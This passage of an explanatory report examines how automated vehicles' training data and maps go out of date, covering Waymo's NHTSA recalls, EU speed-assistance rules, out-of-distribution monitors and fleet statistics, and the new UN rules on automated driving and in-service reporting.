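Specialised training gave a score five points higher than the better general model's, but the general model drove slightly more routes successfully. Some of BF++'s advantage in collisions may come from a separate lidar that slowed the car for obstacles. BF++ takes about 10 milliseconds to produce a path on a desktop graphics card, while SimLingo takes 727 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 20 m.

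BF++ also performed much worse in unfamiliar towns. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sahu and colleagues scored its predicted paths at 0.97 in the simulated towns where it had trained and 0.40 in four others. Its score for the edges of work zones fell from about 0.72 to 0.17. *WorkDrive* (2026) argues that a vehicle in a work zone has to reason about what is visible at that moment, because patterns memorised from routine driving won't fit.

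Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 vehicles after its cars drove into freeway construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA. On six occasions in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

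Waymo says its vehicles safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site. At that rate, 13 failures in 38 days would be about one per 29,000 passes. But all 13 happened on freeways, and the 10,000 daily passes presumably include many on city streets, so the failure rate on freeways was probably much higher.

These failures are only partly due to outdated data. Each closure made the map wrong overnight, but freeway work zones existed long before Waymo released the software, and the same cars would probably have failed in one on their first day.

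### When the law changes and the road does not

In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on "restricted" roads from 30 to 20 mph. According to the navigation company Trimble Maps, these are roads with lampposts no more than 200 yards apart. Councils changed the signs at the entrances to many towns, but side streets with lampposts and no speed signs looked the same after the change.

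A monitor that checks camera images for anything unusual cannot detect this. Suppose it calculates a score s(x) for each image x and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The score might measure how far the image is from the training data or how uncertain the network is. The streets look the same as before, so the images have the same distribution, and so do their scores:

P_after(s(x) > τ) = P_before(s(x) > τ)

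The image doesn't contain the new rule, so the alarm rate stays the same whatever score and threshold the monitor uses. The network still predicts "30 mph" with the same confidence as on the day before the rule changed, and a car travelling at that speed needs 2.25 times the braking distance it would need at 20 mph.

These streets are still labeled 30 in a frozen test set, so a corrected network that outputs 20 is marked wrong. A developer who rejects any update that lowers the test score would reject the correction.

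The vehicle needs more than the camera image to learn of the new limit. It needs its location, since an identical street across the border in England may still have a limit of 30 mph. Slower traffic might be a clue, but congestion slows traffic too, and many drivers ignore a new limit. Comparing the limit inferred from the image with the one on the map reveals the change only if one of them is up to date, because otherwise both are 30 mph.

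Someone therefore has to translate the law into map data. When France lowered the limit on many rural roads in 2018, HERE wrote rules to pick out the affected roads by their attributes, and the French authorities supplied the exceptions. After the Welsh change, Trimble released the new data first in one product and later in others, so two of its customers on the same street could have had different limits in their data. A system that warns drivers at 5 mph over the limit would do so at 25 mph with the new data and at 35 mph with the old.

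### A legal duty to keep speed limits current

European law sets a specific duty to maintain such data. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is a driver aid that determines the speed limit from cameras, a map or both, and warns the driver or holds the car back when it exceeds that limit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to determine the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a public-road test, and over at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types.

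Manufacturers must maintain that reliability for at least 14 years after they build the car. If the system relies on map data, they must offer owners an update at least once a year, free for the first seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. The regulation also lists each country's speed-limit signs. When that list changes, the updates must cover the change where necessary. For a camera system, this could mean retraining the sign reader in cars sold years earlier.

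HERE's estimate suggests why the duty has to last so long. If 10% of speed limits change each year, and each is equally likely to change, a perfect map without updates would be 90% correct after one year, 48% after seven and 23% after fourteen. Yearly updates would keep it above 90%, but there would be almost no room for other errors just before each update. A camera can correct some outdated limits by reading signs, but up to 60% of speed limits have no explicit sign, according to HERE.

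The duty has gaps. The 90% requirement does not cover signs that are damaged, hidden or obscured by bad weather. Where speed limits differ between regions of a country, the system is allowed to use the more common one, so a compliant system could keep showing the old limit in a region that made a change like the Welsh one. Manufacturers must make updates available, but owners may never install them. At periodic roadworthiness tests, the regulation lets inspectors check the warning light and the software, but it does not provide for another drive on public roads.

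The regulation also concerns a driver aid, and the driver remains responsible for obeying the speed limit. Manufacturers may have ISA switch off while an automated system controls the speed. Automated driving systems fall under general approval law, but the ISA rule is a useful model because it combines a minimum score with a lifetime and an update interval.

### Map updates, map-free driving and official notices

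Map updates handle permanent changes well, including legal ones, but they arrive only after somebody has noticed the change. Until then, every vehicle on that road is using the wrong map. Updates are also expensive. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people annotating the road by hand to the centimetre and then validating the result. Its researchers could not obtain a correct map for a part of their own campus that was under construction.

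A vehicle can instead build a map from its sensors as it drives, so it has no stored map to go out of date. But it can't map a lane hidden behind a truck, as Lambert and Hays note, or read a speed limit that no sign displays. The network that builds the map was also trained on past recordings, and BF++'s results in unfamiliar towns show how much a new layout can matter. A vehicle that drives without a stored map therefore depends more on its training data.

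Of these remedies, only notices from road authorities can arrive before the change. They suit new laws and planned closures, such as those in Phoenix. Waymo's response to the recall included better ways of identifying planned construction zones. Connected Automated Driving's *Overview of datasets for challenging automated driving scenarios* (2026) reports that developers now need data from the road infrastructure as well as the vehicle for the hardest cases.

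Road authorities in Europe can send changes in speed limits and other road data to map makers through TN-ITS, a technical standard for such notices. *New legislation will boost availability of digital speed limit information*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), describes pilot services in several countries. However, the standard is useful only if authorities supply the data. The European Commission proposed in 2021 that updates should cover all roads, but ETSC's *EU Member States take an axe to digital speed limit map data* (2023) reported that member states tried to remove most roads from the requirement. The ISA regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) binds manufacturers but only encourages member states to place speed-limit signs correctly.

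*Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) recommends treating cameras and maps as complementary for ISA. The vehicle then needs a rule for when they disagree. Cones across a mapped lane should override the map, while on a street without signs the map should override a camera model that learned the old default speed limit. Neither rule helps when a crew closes a lane without notice and the camera model fails to recognise the cones. The safest response to that uncertainty is to slow down, as Waymo's updated software does whenever it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.

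## Monitoring: what on-board detectors, fleet statistics and incident reports pick up

A car can slow down for something unfamiliar only if its software recognizes it as unfamiliar. Developers try to detect unfamiliar things on board, one image at a time. They can also compare statistics from the whole fleet with the original data, or wait for incident reports.

### Flagging unfamiliar images on board

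Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike a model's training data. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built monitors that do this in three steps.

First, a vision foundation model (a large pretrained network) turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features. The study's best monitor used 768 features per image. Images with similar content get similar lists.

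The second step gives the image a score. A simple score is the cosine similarity between the image's features *f* and the average features *f̄* of the training images:

cos(f, f̄) = f · f̄ / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. But an average can be misleading, because the average of motorways and narrow streets resembles neither. Other methods estimate a density, meaning how common such features are in the training data. One of them, the normalizing flow, learns a reversible function *g* that reshapes the cloud of training features into a standard bell curve *N*. The density is then

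p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J(f)|

where the last factor corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *f*.

The third step is a threshold. The monitor flags any image whose density falls below it.

Keser and colleagues used Cityscapes street scenes as the normal data and set each monitor's threshold to accept 95% of normal images. They then counted as misses the unusual images that each monitor also accepted. The table compares their best monitor, which combined the foundation model Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow, with the best of seven older methods on each test. The older methods use the perception network's own internal values or outputs.

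| Unusual images | Misses, best new monitor | Misses, best older method |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 43% |
| Objects that software added to the picture | 2% | 86% |
| Thick artificial fog | 0% | 6% |
| Artificial rain | 2% | 0% |

The new monitor did much better on unfamiliar objects, which matter most for coverage decay. It did less well on subtle changes, missing 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of those with real rain. The real rain was only in the street, while the artificial rain included drops on the lens, which change the whole picture. The choice of foundation model also mattered a lot, as monitors built on DINOv2 instead missed at least 30% of the real obstacles.

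### The rider who looks normal

An e-scooter rider is harder to flag than an obstacle lying in the road. These monitors score the whole image, and one e-scooter changes little of an ordinary street scene. Scoring each person separately would help, but the cropped image of the rider would still show someone standing upright in ordinary clothes, with a thin board at the bottom.

Because e-scooter riders resemble pedestrians, a detector that flags unusual crops can miss most of them. In an invented example, the similarity between a crop and the average pedestrian follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, centred on 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.87 for e-scooter riders. If the detector flags crops below about 0.85, it flags 5% of pedestrians but only 26% of riders, so roughly three in four riders pass as normal.

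An e-scooter rider may be easier to detect from the network's outputs than from the image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes OOD monitors from monitors that look for signs of error in the model's own behaviour, such as labels that flip from one frame to the next and objects that suddenly disappear. For an e-scooter rider, such signs would include a label that alternates between "pedestrian" and "cyclist", or a "pedestrian" moving at 6 m/s, although a sprinter can also reach that speed.

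Neither check works if the network steadily outputs "pedestrian" and the rider is stuck behind people on foot. The mistake is probably harmless then, at least until the path clears.

### False alarms

The benchmark's threshold is set to flag 5% of ordinary images. A car that analyses one image every 10 m would therefore raise five false alarms per kilometre.

In the earlier risk example, the new road user was in view for 0.0025% of the distance driven when the budget ran out. At that rate, it appears in 25 of every million images. If the monitor performed as well as it did on real obstacles, it would flag 21 of those 25, but it would also flag 50,000 ordinary images, or about 2,400 false alarms for each correct one. A car can't brake for all of those, and no team of annotators could look through them.

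The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) describes a disciplined way to choose one for a monitor of operating conditions. The developer first sets a limit on how often the monitor may exclude normal conditions, then calibrates the threshold on normal data that wasn't used to build the monitor. A lower limit requires more data, and a limit of one in a million needs about a million independent samples, because a smaller set can't show what such a rare normal case looks like. The calibration holds only while normal conditions stay the same, so the first snowfall of the year could push exclusions over the limit in a morning.

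A stricter threshold also makes a monitor miss more. In the invented example, limiting the monitor to flagging 0.1% of pedestrians cuts the share of e-scooter riders it flags from 26% to 2%.

Christensen and colleagues exclude neural out-of-distribution detectors from their method because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and even operational design domain (ODD). That is a fair objection to using foundation models as monitors. A model that has never learned to tell a new type of vehicle from an old one will also give both similar features, so it may not flag the new one.

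### Comparing new recordings with old ones

A single image is weak evidence that the world has changed, but a fleet records millions of images. An engineer can use a two-sample test to check whether this month's recordings differ from the original dataset by more than chance would explain.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. For every value *x*, the engineer calculates the share of old recordings in which the feature is at most *x*, F_old(x), and the same share for the new recordings, F_new(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

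D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

With *n* independent recordings in each set, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time if nothing has changed.

The mixture model shows why this test can miss an e-scooter. If a share *e* of the new recordings contains something new, the true gap can't exceed *e*, however strange the new thing looks. To detect a share of 0.0025%, the test would need about six billion images in each set. A fleet that drives 20 million km a year and keeps one image every 10 m collects two billion a year. By contrast, about a hundred images would be enough to detect a spell of bad weather that shifts a feature by 20 percentage points.

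The test works far better on a narrower set. E-scooter riders might be 1% of the people near the road, in which case about 37,000 people in each set are enough. These should be different people, not many frames of the same few. Testing many features brings back the problem of false alarms, because 768 tests at the 5% level will produce about 38 alarms on average when nothing has changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two recordings are:

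MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the two sets come from the same distribution, recordings are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. MMD can detect unusual combinations of features that look normal individually, such as a pedestrian's outline with a cyclist's speed. But rare novelties also have little effect on it. If riders make up a share *e* of the new set, MMD² is *e*² times what it would be if the new set contained only riders, which is one ten-thousandth for a share of 1%.

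SafeML compares the distribution of the training data with that of new data, class by class, and treats a large distance between them as a warning that the classifier may be unreliable. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tried to link these distances to accuracy. They trained a classifier on individual objects cut out of nuImages, a set of driving photographs with 23 classes, and calculated five distances, including Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Accuracy averaged 91%, and classes with larger distances tended to have lower accuracy. Road barriers, which come in many shapes, had the lowest accuracy at 76%, and their distances also stood out.

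This is only a first step towards detecting decay. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the study shows that the distances track how hard a class is, but not whether they grow as the street changes. Bergler and colleagues also had the correct class of every object. On the road, a monitor has only the network's own labels, so it would count e-scooter riders as pedestrians and compare them with a much larger group. The researchers also left open how large a distance should trigger a warning and how to calculate it fast enough for use in a moving car.

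### Counting particular events

A developer who has some idea of what to look for can count it directly. Perception software follows each object from frame to frame and stores the result as a track. Useful counts include tracks with no stable class, "pedestrian" tracks faster than 3 m/s, and requests for remote assistance from a human operator. These counts need to be divided by distance driven, because a growing fleet will record more of everything even on an unchanged street. Waymo's recall filings covered 1,212 vehicles for software from before November 2024 and 4,488 two years later.

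A vehicle requests remote assistance when its software detects a difficulty, so it does not send a request when a network confidently mislabels an object as "pedestrian".

A safety performance indicator (SPI) ties a measured quantity, such as one of these counts, to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses a set threshold, the claim may no longer hold. For the claim "nearly everyone here is on foot, on a bicycle or in a wheelchair", the indicator could be encounters with people travelling any other way, with a threshold of one per 10,000 km. In the risk example, exposure starts at one per 100,000 km and doubles every six months. It crosses the threshold after about 20 months, 14 months before the risk budget runs out. That might be enough time to collect data and release new software.

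The difficult part is writing a claim that gives a measurable indicator, such as "all pedestrians move at less than 3 m/s" rather than "the dataset is representative".

### A shift is not always harmful

Most of the changes these monitors detect will be harmless. New bus paint schemes, Christmas lights and a repainted bridge all change the statistics of the images, but a good network still processes them correctly. Dario and colleagues describe out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as at best a rough proxy for detecting a model's errors, since a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one.

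An experiment by Keser and colleagues gives an idea of how rough a guide to errors the monitor's score is. They trained networks that label every pixel of an image on Cityscapes and tested them on Indian streets. One network's labels overlapped with the correct ones by 43.6% on average. On the quarter of the images that the monitor scored as most familiar, the overlap was 49.4%. The score therefore contains some information about errors, but discarding three quarters of the images raised the overlap by only about six percentage points.

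Engineers would rather measure errors directly, but that requires correct labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that such labels are often unavailable once a system is in use, so people monitor shifts in the data instead.

A fleet operator can label a small sample of whatever the monitor flags. If the network is wrong on 60% of new road users and 2% of familiar ones, 50 labelled examples are plenty to show the difference. Engineers then have to replay the recordings to find out whether the errors would have changed how the car drove. Labelling only flagged images would miss new road users that the monitor scored as normal, so the sample should include some unflagged images too.

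### What Waymo's recalls reveal

When a vehicle operator in the United States recalls its software, it files a public report with NHTSA. Waymo's filings from 2025 and 2026 are the best public record of how a large driverless fleet fails. We can apply the earlier test for decay to each case by asking whether the same vehicle would have passed at the same place on approval day.

**Gates and chains.** Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between 2022 and 2024, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers software released before 7 November 2024. According to a letter from NHTSA, Waymo had repaired all 1,212 vehicles by 26 December 2024, before the recall report of May 2025. Chains across driveways were in use before cars, so the software almost certainly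 had this gap from the start.

**Stopped school buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. The cars already had a function to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and made the car drive on.

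Here the system had changed while the world had not. The case also gives a rare look at fleet monitoring at work:

- On 22 September, field monitoring picked up what turned out to be the first known event.
- In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses, and found the cause.
- On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule.
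- By 17 November, every affected vehicle had it.

The decision came 38 days after the first event, and the fix was complete after 56 days. Police issued 12 citations in the meantime, and no collisions occurred.

The fix may not have been enough. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing it, Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête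 sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Citations are a weaker measure than the rate Waymo's own engineers used, because they depend on somebody catching the car.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car came to floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. The software detected that the water might be impassable, and the car slowed down but drove on. Floods are not new, and a better OOD detector would not have helped, because the car detected the hazard but responded to it poorly. Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

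Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed lanes in construction zones in April and May 2026, and resumed it on 25 June with new software, according to its NHTSA filing. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The company halted freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall, for which it was still working on a remedy.

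As in the spring, outdated maps explain only part of these failures. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, so its cars were driving in a setting they could not yet handle reliably.

*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo's second recall of November 2026 followed a collision. The car had obeyed an officer's hand signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Police have directed traffic by hand for over a century, so the practice was not a recent change.

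None of these cases is a clean example of coverage decay. Two were gaps in handling long-familiar things, one came from a software change, one from a weakness in the driving decision, and one mostly from a wider ODD. This is some evidence that decay is not the main reason today's driverless cars fail, but it is limited because all the cases come from one company that updates its software often and has a large fleet recording new data every day. Such a company may well repair decay before it causes a recall. A carmaker that sells vehicles to private owners and updates them once a year might have a different record.

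The filings are also poor evidence of dataset decay. Waymo left the field for the cause empty in the reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, though the school-bus report gives the cause elsewhere. The form doesn't require a company to state whether its training data contained the object its car hit.

### How long each signal takes

Decay could also be missing from the recalls because crashes are too rare to reveal it. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), a report for the British transport ministry, divides monitoring into lagging measures, such as airbag deployments, and leading measures, such as near misses and uncertain classifications. Lagging measures rarely give false alarms, but the events are few and come late. Leading measures cover many more risky situations, but with less certainty about each. Chapman recommends using both.

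The risk example shows how large the difference in speed can be. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million km a year and the new road user has just used up the spare half of the budget. There are then 5e-4 encounters and 5e-9 crashes per km. One encounter in 10,000 becomes a conflict, in which the vehicle and the road user will collide unless the vehicle reacts.

| Event involving the new road user | Expected per year | Average wait for the first | Wait for a 95% chance of at least one |
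|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 10,000 | 53 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Conflict | 1 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Crash | 0.1 | 10 years | 30 years |

Conflicts are too rare to be of much use to a fleet of this size, and crash statistics are of no practical use. Known causes produce 0.1 crashes a year, and the new road user raises this to 0.2. The operator would need around 90 years of records to detect that doubling with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

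The table holds exposure fixed, but in the example it starts low and grows. By the time the budget runs out, 2.8 years after approval, the fleet has had about 7,000 encounters with the new road user and an expected 0.07 crashes. There is a 93% chance that it has had no crash with one, so an operator that relied on crash reports alone would probably see no sign that its vehicles were no longer safe enough. If the growth continued, the expected number of crashes would reach one after about 4.7 years, when the total crash rate would be seven times the budget.

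These figures are for the most severe crashes. If minor crashes were a hundred times as common, the fleet would have ten a year with the new road user, and a careful investigator could spot the pattern within months. The true ratio may be lower, because a car that hits an unprotected rider often injures them badly. Chapman also warns that automatic triggers miss many low-severity events.

So encounter counts are by far the fastest signal, but only if the monitor can recognise the new road user. If it classifies every rider as a pedestrian, the 10,000 encounters are hidden in a much larger count. A fleet that passes two pedestrians per kilometre records 40 million a year, and 10,000 more is an increase of 0.025%, far smaller than the increase a sunny spring would cause.

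A monitor that recognises only some of the riders can give much less warning. If the indicator's threshold is one encounter per 10,000 km, as before, and the monitor recognises only a quarter of the riders, the count crosses the threshold two doublings, or one year, late. The warning then comes two months before the budget runs out instead of 14.

### Signals from outside the vehicle

A developer can get around the recognition problem by learning about the new road user from a source other than the monitor. An engineer who knows that cargo bikes are becoming popular can search stored recordings for them with an open-vocabulary detector and count the past encounters that the monitor misclassified. This requires the developer to have kept the recordings, including those that seemed ordinary at the time.

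Registration data are useful for tracking new car and van designs, because these need approval and number plates before anyone can drive them on public roads. The developer can learn what a model looks like, when it goes on sale and roughly how fast its numbers grow. Many places don't register bicycles or e-scooters, so for these the developer needs import or sales figures, which don't show where people ride.

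City permits for rental fleets fill part of that gap, because they can specify the area, the starting date and the maximum number of vehicles. They would have given warning of the jump in exposure that a rental launch causes. But they leave out privately owned scooters, so they are better for predicting when the jump will happen than for estimating the total number of scooters.

A company needs an outside source to learn about changes in traffic law, because a new default speed limit, for example, doesn't alter the camera images. Somebody at the company has to read the legal notices for every place where the cars drive and work out which labels, map entries and tests the changes make obsolete.

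Chapman lists feedback from passengers, other road users and the media among the leading measures, but warns that it can be subjective and hard to compare. Such feedback was useful in the school-bus case. In September 2025, the same month as the first event in Waymo's own chronology, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. The school district in Austin later documented 19 illegal passings, including one in which the student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). The district's letter described what the cars did, whereas sales figures and permits can only help a developer predict what its cars will meet.

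## Duties after approval in standards and law

A manufacturer that learns of a new kind of road user, from its own counts or from a city permit, must still decide whether to act. Standards and laws can limit that choice. They can require the manufacturer to watch for changes in the world, specify when it must act, require it to update its data, and assign someone outside the company to check.

### Voluntary standards

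The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, is guidance, so nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to. It is meant to help manufacturers achieve and maintain SOTIF. Clause 13 covers the period after customers start using a function, with separate parts on what to observe and on how to evaluate and resolve the problems that turn up.

Each manufacturer sets its own acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable. One of ISO's examples is an accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. Such a criterion works like the risk budget in the earlier example, so a manufacturer could meet it for years without doing anything about e-scooters.

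The standard lists several remedies for when the risk is too high, including changing the system, restricting what it does and handing control to the driver. A manufacturer whose detector makes errors with e-scooter riders could retrain it on new recordings, or keep its vehicles out of the districts where people ride e-scooters, which would need no new data.

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document that extends SOTIF to AI components, goes further on data by giving each dataset a life cycle that includes maintenance. It also covers collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. A developer who follows it can't treat the dataset as finished at approval. But it sets no fixed interval for renewing the dataset, and it is also voluntary.

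UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, relies on safety performance indicators. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to revisit the safety case. This can force action long before anyone is hurt. However, the developer chooses the claims and the indicators, so a change that nobody thought to measure triggers no review. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment, which gives an outsider a chance to notice the omission.

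Voluntary standards may gain some legal force indirectly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, wants regulators to accept compliance with established standards, including ISO 21448, wherever a new United Nations rule covers the same topics.

### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted two texts on automated driving that have much the same content. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a treaty in which an authority approves each vehicle type and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a second treaty, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

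Neither text binds manufacturers yet. Regulation No. 185 becomes law unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026, and would then enter into force immediately, according to a notification from the United Nations (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date of entry into force as January 2027. The GTR takes effect only through national law. Each country in the treaty should start a process to adopt all or part of it, but can decline if it explains why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

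Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the automated driving system's life. They must also monitor and report on how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026). The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

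The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR) than on strict tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The rules contain no single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, contrasts the safety case with a "bright-line performance metric".

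This design suits coverage decay better than a one-off test would. A test written in 2026 would itself be a frozen test set, and every manufacturer would pass it by handling the road users of 2026. Procedures can respond to things nobody foresaw, but only if they include monitoring for them.

### What a manufacturer has to report

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report that the draft GTR requires from manufacturers: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports that follow up significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends.

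The thresholds for individual events mostly concern harm that has already happened. In the draft, they included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that these thresholds are too low. It argues that somebody who gets a bandage from a pharmacy might count as injured, and that a modern car may need towing because of minor damage to a sensor.

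Raising the low reporting threshold would make coverage decay harder to detect, because it would discard the minor crashes that are most likely to reveal the change in time. In the earlier example, reports of severe crashes alone would probably contain nothing about the new road user by the time the risk budget runs out. If minor crashes are a hundred times as common, the fleet would have had about 35 of them by then, including seven that involved the new road user. An official who read all 35 reports would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

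Periodic reports could reveal the change even without crashes, provided that they count encounters. Suppose a manufacturer reports once a year and uses the earlier threshold of one encounter per 10,000 km. The recorded rate crosses the threshold at month 20 and appears in the report at month 24, about ten months before the budget runs out. If the monitor recognises only a quarter of the riders, the recorded rate doesn't cross the threshold until month 32, and the next report, at month 36, comes two months after the budget runs out.

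Consumer Reports also wants manufacturers to report the distance driven with the system engaged, because crash counts mean little without it. Encounter counts have the same limitation. Consumer Reports also wants them to report whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain (ODD) at the time, which would help investigators distinguish coverage decay from use of the system outside its ODD.

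The duty to report an event is separate from the duty to fix its cause. In May 2026 SAE, an association that writes engineering standards, proposed guidance on when a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk. A "degradation" or "limitation" of the system would count only if its frequency and severity make the risk unreasonable within the declared ODD (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

SAE's wording fits coverage decay well in one respect, since a vehicle can become too risky without leaving its ODD or breaking down. But under this wording, a known gap in the data is not enough to require action. At approval, the new road user in the example uses 1% of the risk budget, and no sensible reading of SAE's text would require the manufacturer to respond. If the obligation starts only when the budget runs out, the manufacturer begins collecting data when it already needs the finished software. Six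 months after the budget runs out, the new road user's contribution has doubled and the total is 50% over budget. The manufacturer would have to restrict its vehicles in the meantime.

### "No new behaviours"

One draft paragraph in the guidance document for the UN texts comes close to describing coverage decay. It explains the part of the safety case that describes the ODD, and it contained the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows". In April 2026 WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed adding traffic density and "dynamic element types" to the phrase, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

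Dynamic elements are the things that move within an ODD, mainly other traffic. An e-scooter would be a new type of dynamic element, while more cargo bikes would change the density of traffic. The original wording arguably missed both, since an e-scooter that keeps to the bike lane at a cyclist's speed introduces no new behaviour. WMG also wanted to add "traffic behaviour" to a sentence about traffic laws. The definition of the ODD doesn't include how people behave in traffic, so an ODD description can stay accurate even as pedestrians learn to step out in front of automated cars.

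An engineer can use the condition of "no new" element types to judge whether two situations are alike, but it doesn't require manufacturers to look for new types. The guidance can't create such a duty either, because the drafters intended it to support the rules "without introducing new obligations". It also isn't final; the forum received the document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

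In another proposal for the guidance, the European Commission suggests judging the coverage of tests by the operational environment, the vehicle's behavioural competencies, the categories of scenario and the rules of the road, and by how these depend on one another. According to a footnote, no single item is enough. The list does not include the date of the evidence, so tests from 2026 could score equally well on all four items in 2031, unless somebody had updated the description of the environment.

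The regulation has its own class list, which can also go out of date. One annex lists the behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026 experts discussed a request from the organisation Sentient Futures to add animals to the definition of "other road user" but postponed the decision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. If adding animals takes several meetings, the list will probably not keep up with new products on the street.

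### Who checks the manufacturer's work

Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority audits the safety management system and assesses the safety case. But the authority may be in a different country from the vehicles. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also covered countries that only accept another country's approval. The British representative answered that it covered only the authority granting the approval. A city with a sudden influx of e-scooters might therefore depend on the expertise of an authority that has never dealt with them.

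The rules also have gaps in how authorities should check compliance. In October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out requirements with no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It also called the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent. These may be drafting errors, but duties with no assessment provision are easy to neglect.

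Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes the safety assessment of such systems in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The EU-funded project CERTAIN is developing a system for this assessment, because ordinary roadworthiness inspections, which check things like tyre tread, can't assess complex driving software. For example, they can't show whether a perception system recognises this year's vehicles.

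The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. The association has an interest in lighter assessment, but the concern is reasonable. An official checking whether a dataset has lost coverage would need to know what is in it and what is on the street, and the manufacturer controls most of the information about both.

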